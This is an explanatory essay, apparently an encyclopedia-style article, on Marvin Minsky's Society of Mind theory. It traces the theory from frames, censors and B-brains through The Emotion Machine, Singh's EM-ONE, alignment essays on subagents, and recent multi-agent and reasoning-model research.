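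A frame is a set of pronomes that become active together, each controlling what fills a slot. When the child moves a block from the floor to the top of the tower, one pronome holds the block, another the floor and a third the tower top. Minsky calls a frame for such a change a Trans-frame and credits Roger Schank with much of the idea. Several frames can share the same pronomes. This is the frame-system of 1974, which Minsky now calls a "frame-array".

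According to *25.6 The Frame Idea*, Minsky arrived at this scheme a full decade after the frame-system. He still did not know how a person could see many bricks in a wall at once. Copying the brick frame for every brick seemed impractical to him. He guessed that people match the frame to one brick and assume that it applies to the others that look like it.

### Goals and mistakes

To explain why the child keeps adding blocks, Minsky borrowed a design that Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had studied in the late 1950s, which he calls a difference-engine. As he describes it in *7.8 Difference-Engines*, the machine contains a description of a desired situation. Differences between that and the actual situation arouse its subagents, each of which acts to reduce a difference. If the tower is too short, the difference in height arouses Add. If the tower falls over, the difference gets larger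 and building starts again, so the system looks persistent from the outside.

In this theory, a goal is just the stored description. Minsky likes this definition because it does not mention the person who has the goal, so several agencies in one mind can have different goals without the person being aware of them. He grants that it does not explain why people are happy when they succeed. The definition also assumes that the machine can compare the two situations. Singh points out that there is no general way to build a difference-engine, because no single method compares all kinds of representation.

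People also learn what not to do. Suppose a child once pulled a block from under a tower and the tower fell. A suppressor, which Minsky describes in *27.2 Suppressors*, recognises the state of mind that came just before the mistake and blocks the action. The child must then wait until another idea comes up. A censor saves this time by acting earlier. In the tower example, it could steer Find away from the supporting blocks before the child thinks of taking one. But censors need more memory than suppressors, as *27.3 Censors* explains, because they have to recognise all the ways of reaching a mistake, and there are more of these the further back one goes.

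Minsky suspected that censors and similar agents might make up most of human memory. He also thought that jokes help people learn about faulty reasoning so that they can avoid it. He took the idea of censors from Freud. He supposed that experimental psychologists had neglected it because it is hard to study what people do *not* think, a difficulty that also applies to his own estimate of how many censors there are.

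A mind can repeat itself, wander, or get lost in details during almost any task, not just building with blocks. In *6.4 B-Brains*, Minsky divides the brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain can learn to detect and interrupt repetition or confusion without understanding the A-brain's task, much as a management consultant can help a business without knowing its trade.

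The B-brain's ignorance can also lead it to interfere with useful repetition. If someone is adding up a long column of numbers, the B-brain may mistake the work for a loop and interrupt it by making the person bored. Stacking blocks would presumably look much the same to it. Minsky also mentions a C-brain that watches the B-brain, and so on, but another observer would not help unless it could tell a long job from a stuck one.

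### Builder against Wrecker

Children also like knocking towers down, so in *3.1 Conflict* Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Eventually the tower is high enough for Wrecker to smash, but Builder is still set to make it higher. Both agents work for Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three come under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

Minsky's principle of non-compromise is that a lasting conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens that agent against its own competitors. If Builder and Wrecker keep obstructing each other, Play-with-Blocks loses strength and the child may pick up a doll. If the conflict continues, Play weakens as well, and Eat or Sleep takes over. Even then, Wrecker may kick the tower over, because that takes so little time.

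Kirkus Reviews (1987) complained that Minsky said less about who finally decides things in this society. But the principle is meant to work without anyone in that role. Minsky writes that a mind does not necessarily need a top centre of control, and that some conflicts never end. He accepts that the principle may seem extreme, because a good human supervisor would try to settle the quarrel immediately. Small agents do not know enough to negotiate, but larger agencies might. He imagines Wrecker agreeing to wait for one more block in return for a louder crash.

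In Singh's different account of non-compromise, a mental manager treats the conflict as a sign that it should reformulate the problem, and brings in a third agent with a perspective from which the conflict disappears. This does not describe what happens to Builder and Wrecker. Sleep, which has no perspective on how high a tower ought to be, takes control because it has become relatively stronger. The glossary's definition is somewhere in between. It recommends ignoring both sides and yielding control to another, independent agency, but that agency need not know anything about the dispute.

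Singh's account fits a later chapter much better. There Minsky discusses the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's experiments on how children judge amounts. If someone pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, most five-year-olds think there is more water, while children a few years older know the amount is the same. In *Papert's Principle*, an excerpt from the paperback edition, Minsky (1988) proposes that the older child has a new "administrative" agent called Appearance. It answers "more" when an agent called Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. When both are active it gives no answer, and the mind looks for help from other agencies, one of which could have registered that nobody added any water.

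Here the third party does have relevant information, but Minsky is now using one name for two mechanisms. The first needs only a rule by which conflict weakens an agent, while the second needs an administrator that gives no answer in the right cases and another agency that can supply the right answer. A child has to acquire both somehow, and a conflict between Tall and Thin does not by itself create either.

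### How a mind grows

The older child in this account still has Tall and Thin, and they work as before. This is an example of Papert's principle, the hypothesis that many steps in mental growth depend less on acquiring new skills than on building new ways to manage the old ones.

Minsky has a good reason to expect minds to grow by adding managers. The more a mind has built on a skill, the more damage it does by changing that skill to handle an exception. Replacing the skill is also difficult, because a new method usually works worse than the old one at first, so the person seldom uses it and it never matures. Adding a manager avoids both problems. But the old skills remain, along with their mistakes, and the managers have to keep compensating for them.

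Goals need a separate explanation, because a child can learn to manage skills without learning what to want. Minsky proposed that praise or blame from a parent, or from another person the child is attached to, changes the child's goals, while success and failure with the blocks mostly change the child's methods.

### Agents without a common language

Agents would be easier to manage if they could explain themselves to each other. Carl Hewitt, also at MIT, was developing programs made of "actors" that solved problems by exchanging messages, and found that this made the programs much easier to control. Minsky and Papert thought that most of their agents would be too simple to understand such messages. In a passage Singh quotes, Minsky argues that the smaller two languages are, the harder it is to translate between them, because they have too few meanings. If Grasp can only close the fingers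 and See can only report edges, nothing in one agent's language corresponds to anything in the other's.

Agencies must therefore use one another without understanding how the others work, which Minsky calls exploitation. In *ONR Final Report 1988* (Minsky, 1988), written for the US Navy research office that funded the project, he adds that even managers have to work from their subordinates' summaries, because the details would otherwise overwhelm them.

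Minsky's best example of exploitation comes from his own experience. Bored and sleepy while working on a problem, he imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working, although Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. Minsky thinks his agency for work used anger to hold off sleep. He argues that it had to work through a fantasy because a mind in which work could simply switch off sleep would soon wear out the body, so evolution must have removed such direct connections. Using a fantasy to keep working is easy to recognise from ordinary life, but the evolutionary explanation is a guess, and Minsky's only support for it is the harm that direct connections would do.

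The book includes ways for agents to send signals. Many agents can share a bundle of wires, with each signal using a random selection of them. Singh traces this scheme to Calvin Mooers. If each signal uses 5 of 50 wires, more than two million signals are possible, and two chosen at random will rarely be the same. The wires have no meaning at first, so the receiving agents must learn which patterns matter. In other cases no message is necessary. One agency may record where a block is relative to a child's body while another records where it is in the room. An agent called a paranome links the two records so that changing one also changes the other.

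### The self

People feel sure that somebody is in charge of their minds, even though no agent is. Minsky calls this belief in a Self, which he capitalizes, a myth. The Self is supposed to be a special part of the mind that does the real thinking and wanting. He thinks the myth is still useful and calls selves "practical necessities". A person who makes a long-range plan has to keep other agencies from dropping it an hour later, and ideas about what one is and ought to be help to slow such changes down.

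Something can be both a myth and a necessity, since a false belief can help someone stick to a plan. But Minsky's explanation is incomplete because it does not identify the agents that hold this belief or show how the belief restrains the others. To explain where the myth comes from, he writes that "we construct" it because there are no persons in our heads. On his own theory, that "we" should be a group of agents, but he does not describe which ones or what they do.

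### The reviews and the neural networks

Kirkus Reviews found the one-page format frustrating because Minsky took each speculation only so far before jumping to another. It also wanted him to turn some of these speculations into new computer programs. Minsky acknowledged in the book's glossary that its theories "have not yet been simulated", partly because he had not specified them clearly enough and partly because older computers could not run enough agents.

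In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews, by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar. Minsky replied to them in the same issue with a 26-page article, *Society of Mind* (1991). Dyer's review discussed how to build frames in a connectionist system, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. According to Singh, Dyer presented several alternatives to Minsky's scheme, including his own networks and a system called SHRUTI.

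Slots are difficult to implement in a network of simple units. An ordinary program can put a kite in the slot for a present by storing the kite's address there. A network of simple units has no addresses, so it needs another way to connect the kite with that role for a few seconds and then disconnect it. Minsky used the temporary memory in a pronome for this. In SHRUTI, the units for the role and its filler fire at the same moment. Dyer's alternatives therefore concern one of the more important details Minsky had left open, and they leave the idea of a society of agents intact.

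Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch also discussed the theory in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Their chapter *Selfless Minds* presents it as something of a middle way in cognitive science, because it includes both networks and symbolic programs and challenges attempts to build the whole mind from either one alone.

Minsky had argued for such a combination in his 1988 report. He thought that networks were good at connecting things but not so good at keeping them apart. To show why separation matters, he imagined a gene whose product has one use in the heart and another in the brain. A mutation that improves the heart will probably harm the brain, so neither can improve much until the gene has a second copy. By the same reasoning, a mind should have separate agencies that can learn without disturbing one another.

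He therefore expected that a single, highly connected network trained on several very different tasks would suffer more internal interference as it grew. He added that enthusiasts for neural networks would disagree and that only future work could show who was right. Large language models have since provided evidence against this prediction, because one network can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and larger networks have generally done these things better. Minsky also made a complaint that still applies to these networks. When a network adds up many weighted numbers, he said, nobody can tell from the sum what each of them contributed, which makes it hard for another part of the mind to examine the result.

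## The Emotion Machine and attempts to build societies of mind, 1991 to 2026

By 1990 AI researchers had split into two camps, one writing programs that manipulate symbols and the other training neural networks. Minsky argued in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991) that both camps had built systems too inflexible. Symbolic programs could search and plan, but they broke down on exceptions and approximate knowledge. Networks could recognise patterns, but Minsky thought they could barely do more than one thing at a time because they lacked adequate short-term memory.

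Minsky wanted systems that used both, with managers to switch between them. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes, and assume something about Mary's motives. If one of these representations doesn't help with a question, another may. The managers also have to judge similarity by purpose. Two armchairs with the same shape but very different weights are alike to someone who wants to sit down, but not to someone who has to lift them.

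Minsky blamed the lack of such systems on researchers who wanted to explain intelligence with a few principles, as in physics. Neural networks can now do much of what he thought they did badly, including parsing sentences and reasoning toward a goal. But his complaint was about networks with very little built-in structure. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps the preceding text available at every step, which supplies some of the short-term memory he found missing.

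Singh wrote in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the society of mind theory, partly because Minsky had scattered its mechanisms through the book and marked them out only in the glossary. *Polyscheme*, a program in the same spirit by Minsky's student Nicholas Cassimatis, combined several methods of reasoning by having specialist modules all work on the same thing at the same time. Each module could also propose something else for them all to work on.

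### Emotions as ways to think

Minsky's own next step was *The Emotion Machine* (2006). He thought that emotions mostly take something away from rational thought, whereas most people think of them as something added to it, like colour to a black-and-white picture. In a published talk, Minsky (2008) asked his audience to imagine the brain as 400 different computers. They would get in each other's way if they all ran at once, so something has to turn some on and others off. Minsky called each such selection a "way to think".

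Anger, for example, turns off long-range planning and most of the resources for social diplomacy. It turns on a few others that speed up action, but an angry person acts quickly mainly because the slower processes have stopped. Love works similarly. In the book, a man named Charles calls his sweetheart "unbelievably perfect" and says he can scarcely think of anything else. Minsky translates this to mean that no sensible person would believe she is perfect and that most of Charles's mind has stopped working.

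This definition makes "emotion" a very broad word, because reasoning by analogy is also a way to think that turns some resources on and others off. Minsky accepts this because he sees no sharp line between emotion and other thinking. But the definition doesn't explain why anger feels the way it does, which many readers would want a theory of emotions to explain.

The switching depends on critics and selectors. A critic recognises a type of problem, and a selector then turns on a way to think that may suit it. Minsky (2005), in *Part VII. Thinking*, a draft chapter of the book, gives rules such as these:

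- If the problem seems familiar, reason by analogy.
- If it seems unfamiliar, describe it differently.
- If it is still too difficult, divide it into parts.
- If nothing else works, ask another person for help.

When several critics respond at once, the system could follow the one with the highest priority or the most specific advice, but Minsky expected any simple policy to fail in complicated situations. He therefore added higher-level critics that watch the others. If too many critics respond, the system should describe the problem in more detail, and if too few respond, more abstractly.

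Minsky also used critics to reinterpret a medical case. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient, Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. Elliot still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents he might spend a whole day reading one of them. He also showed no sadness or impatience. Damasio suggested that the loss of emotion had damaged his decisions. Minsky proposed the reverse, that the operation had damaged critics, or their connections, that used to switch Elliot between ways of thinking, and that without the switching he no longer had the emotions. Both explanations fit what Damasio observed. Choosing between them would require a patient who had lost only the emotions or only the switching, and Minsky does not offer one.

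### Joan crosses the street

The book arranges these resources in six levels. Minsky (2005) illustrates them in another draft chapter, *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, with a woman called Joan who is crossing a street on her way to deliver a report. She hears a sound, turns her head and sees a car coming fast. She is uneasy about being late, so she sprints across. Afterwards she remembers her injured knee, thinks that she could have been killed, and wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

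Turning her head is an instinctive reaction, the lowest of Minsky's levels. Recognising the car as a danger is a learned reaction. Minsky points out that Joan can't have learned this by trial and error, because an error would probably have killed her. She either worked it out or heard it from someone, so even this simple reaction depends on higher levels.

At the third level, deliberation, Joan compares possible futures. Minsky gives her rules that link a situation and an action to a likely result. For example, if she is in the street and retreats, she will arrive a bit later, while if she crosses, she will arrive slightly earlier but may be injured. She can chain these rules to plan several steps ahead, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly. With two choices at each step, there are 2²⁰ possible 20-step plans, or about a million. Searching forward from the start and backward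 from the goal until the two searches meet in the middle reduces this to 2 × 2¹⁰, or about two thousand. If she correctly guesses the halfway point, she can search each half the same way, which reduces the total to 4 × 2⁵, or 128. The reductions are this large only if each backward step also has just two choices, and Minsky relies on common sense for the guess.

At the fourth level, reflective thinking, Joan reconsiders her decision. She had judged that being late was worse than a small risk of being hit, but she had not considered her knee. To notice this, she needs a record of how she decided. At the fifth level, self-reflection, she judges herself as well as the decision, and thinks she was reckless to risk an injury to save so little time. This requires a model of what she is like. At the sixth level, self-conscious reflection, she wonders about her friends and compares her behaviour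 with her own ideals and those of people she cares about.

Minsky has an imaginary psychologist object that the upper levels all seem to use the same kind of thinking. Minsky agrees that the boundaries are indistinct. His own examples show this, since he first illustrates self-reflection with Joan's unease about being late and later with her thought about the knee. He replies that brains have hundreds of specialised parts, so a theory known to be incomplete should leave room for more. That is a good reason not to insist on a simple theory, but it doesn't favour six levels over five or nine. In his 2008 talk, Minsky conceded that it was probably unnecessary to separate reflective from self-reflective thinking.

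### The reviews and EM-ONE

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The neurologist Richard Restak, in the *Washington Post*, admired the way Minsky broke complicated mental activities into simpler ones but thought he was less good at connecting them to the brain. The complaint is fair, because Minsky used the brain's hundreds of centres to argue against simple theories but didn't identify which of them were the "critics" in his own theory. *Publishers Weekly*'s reviewer warned readers not to look for simple explanations. Starks, in *Review of The Emotion Machine by Marvin Minsky*, called it the "Dullest book by a major scientist I have ever read" and thought it useful only to people who knew almost nothing about the subject.

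Singh (2005) had already built a partial implementation. *EM-ONE*, his doctoral thesis, which Minsky supervised, describes a program that controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, in a world of sticks and boards. Singh's six layers differ slightly from the book's, because he combined instinctive and learned reactions into one layer and put a layer for ideals at the top. He built only the lowest three, for reacting, deliberating and reflecting.

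The program's common sense comes from a library of short stories in a formal notation. In one, Green wants a stick that Pink is holding and grasps it. Pink infers that Green wants the stick, so Pink lets go. From this story, a critic can extract the rule that if you grasp an object, someone may infer that you want to hold it. When the program has a new goal, it looks for a story in which a robot achieved something similar and proposes the same action.

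In Singh's main demonstration, Green tries to add a leg to a half-built table but fails because it can't hold up the table and insert the leg with one arm. It calls Pink, which has not been watching. Pink sees Green holding a stick beside the table, wrongly infers that Green is taking the table apart, and starts to remove another leg. One of Green's critics detects that Pink's apparent goal is the opposite of Green's. The program determines that Pink made this mistake because it missed the first attempt, so Green tries again while Pink watches. Pink then infers the right goal and holds up the table.

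Few programs of the time could recover from a misunderstanding about another robot's intentions, but Singh's demonstration was very narrow. He worked out one scenario in detail and wrote the stories and critics himself rather than having the program learn them. The simulator gave the robots facts such as which objects they could see and who was holding what, so they did not have to interpret camera images. Singh expected the program to do worse without its upper layers, but he left the test of removing them for future work. The thesis therefore shows that critics at three levels can work together on a task designed for them, but not how much the reflective layer helps.

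Singh died in 2006. Two years later, Minsky said nobody with Singh's abilities had appeared and he had found no funding for the full architecture. He hoped a team could build a prototype with some of the abilities of a four-year-old in five or six years. Bo Morgan, who had built much of the robots' simulated world, kept working on the idea. Morgan (2013) lists a 2009 paper on Funk2, a programming language for tracing what happens inside a large system of critics and selectors.

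### Subagents in writing on AI alignment

A related idea, that a mind is made up of subagents with their own aims, spread among people who write about AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, which is harder if people don't have one consistent set of goals. Kaj Sotala's essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, which began in 2019, explains procrastination and inner conflict as disagreements between subagents.

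John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, also from 2019, makes a more mathematical argument. Suppose a mind contains a Builder and a Wrecker, and it accepts a change only if neither objects. Builder vetoes knocking down a tall tower, and Wrecker vetoes rebuilding a ruined one. No single ranking of the two outcomes explains both refusals. Yet this mind can't be tricked into a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, although that risk is the usual reason given for expecting a rational agent to have one complete ranking.

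In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell published a reply, *Why Not Subagents?* They argued that the subagents could often do better by making a deal in advance, such as one giving way in some cases in return for getting its way in others. With enough such deals, the group would behave as though it had a single ranking after all. This resembles the bargain Minsky imagined for Wrecker, but Wentworth's subagents already have clear preferences and know what they are giving up, which is much of what Minsky was trying to explain.

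### Societies of language models

Large language models made it easy to build parts that could negotiate, because the parts could all use English. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They called this a "society of minds" approach. Three copies debating for two rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67% to about 82%. But in 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues reported in *Debate or Vote* that most of the gain usually credited to debate comes from taking the majority answer, which requires no discussion.

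Also in 2023, Mingchen Zhuge, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues built what they called natural language-based societies of mind, with up to 129 members. Some members were language models and others could handle images. They solved problems by exchanging questions and answers, so a model that could not process images could use answers from one that could. This came closer to Minsky's idea than a debate among identical copies of one model, because the members had different abilities.

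Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, call their system "a practical realization of Minsky's Society of Mind theory". It runs the humanoid robot ALTER3 with about twenty modules that work at the same time, without a central schedule. Many of them instruct a large language model to do one job, such as describing the camera image, predicting what will happen next or summarising the last ten memories. The modules exchange messages in plain text and share a database of memories. Other modules watch the system and report on its state, a little like Minsky's B-brain, and one rewrites the instructions of key modules in response to those reports.

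The robot talked to visitors at the 2025 architecture biennale in Venice, and the published record covers about 14 hours. Modules switched themselves on and off throughout, and the robot kept updating a written autobiography. A module called Magi B once suggested juggling flaming torches to hold people's attention. The robot later included the suggestion in its autobiography, with an estimate that it would be "73 percent spectacle, 27 percent chaos".

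Maruyama and colleagues say that the robot developed a personality and that the results support Minsky's theory. The evidence for this is weak because they did not compare the robot with one controlled by a single model, which might have produced an equally lively autobiography. They also write that ALTER3's self comes from its memories rather than from instructions, yet their sample instructions for a Magi module describe it as part of a consciousness and give it a "very dark and pessimistic" personality. The recording does show that loosely connected modules can keep a robot active for a long time without a central controller.

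*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which researchers at Google and MIT published in December 2025, compares single language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to act or converse, with teams of them. The researchers tested 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving single agents and teams the same tools and the same limit on text. On financial analysis, where members can work on separate parts at the same time, teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. So a society of language models is useful for some kinds of work, but adding members does not generally make a system more intelligent.

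### Several voices in one model

A single model can also produce something like a debate. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared these chains with the answers of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, were built on the same base, but only R1 is a reasoning model. Questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in R1's output than in V3's, even after the researchers controlled for length. Shifts in perspective were also more common in R1's output, especially on hard problems.

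To find out whether this helped, Kim and colleagues studied a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that usually appears when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as with "Oh!" They then changed the feature's strength while the model played Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's normal accuracy was 27.1%. Strengthening the feature doubled it to 54.8%, and weakening the feature reduced it to 23.8%.

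They also trained small models on the same correct solutions, written either as conversations or as monologues, and then rewarded them for right answers in Countdown. After 40 steps of this second stage, the version of one model trained on conversations reached about 38% accuracy, and the version trained on monologues reached 28%. The gap was larger with another model, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. However, a version of the first model that skipped the first stage eventually caught up with the one trained on conversations.

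These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can help small models on this kind of puzzle. They are less convincing as evidence of a society, because strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results and backtrack more, and one person working alone can do both. Kim and colleagues used a second language model to count the voices in each chain, and tested its counts on transcripts of human debates. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often the second model counted several voices when there was only one.

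### How much of this is Minsky's theory

Kim and colleagues mention Minsky only in passing. Maruyama and colleagues claim to have realised his theory, but in one important respect they have not. Minsky's agents need no intelligence of their own, whereas the modules in ALTER3 get their intelligence from models such as GPT-4, which could do any of the other modules' jobs if given different instructions. The system may perform well, but it does not explain how intelligence can come from parts that have none.

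Another difference is that language-model agents all understand English, while Minsky's agents share no language. Language-model agents are also general-purpose, like people, while Singh stresses that Minsky's agents are specialised. Language-model agents are closer to the talking "sub-persons" of Minsky and Papert's abandoned draft.

The surprise feature is a better candidate for an agent in Minsky's sense than any of the voices, because it understands nothing and acts mainly through its effects on other parts of the network. When Kim and colleagues strengthened it, about 316 more features related to personality and about 391 more related to expertise became active, after they controlled for length. A K-line works in roughly this way, switching on many other agents at once. But the researchers found these features using a second network trained to break the model's activity into simple pieces,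 and another way of dividing it might have produced different features.
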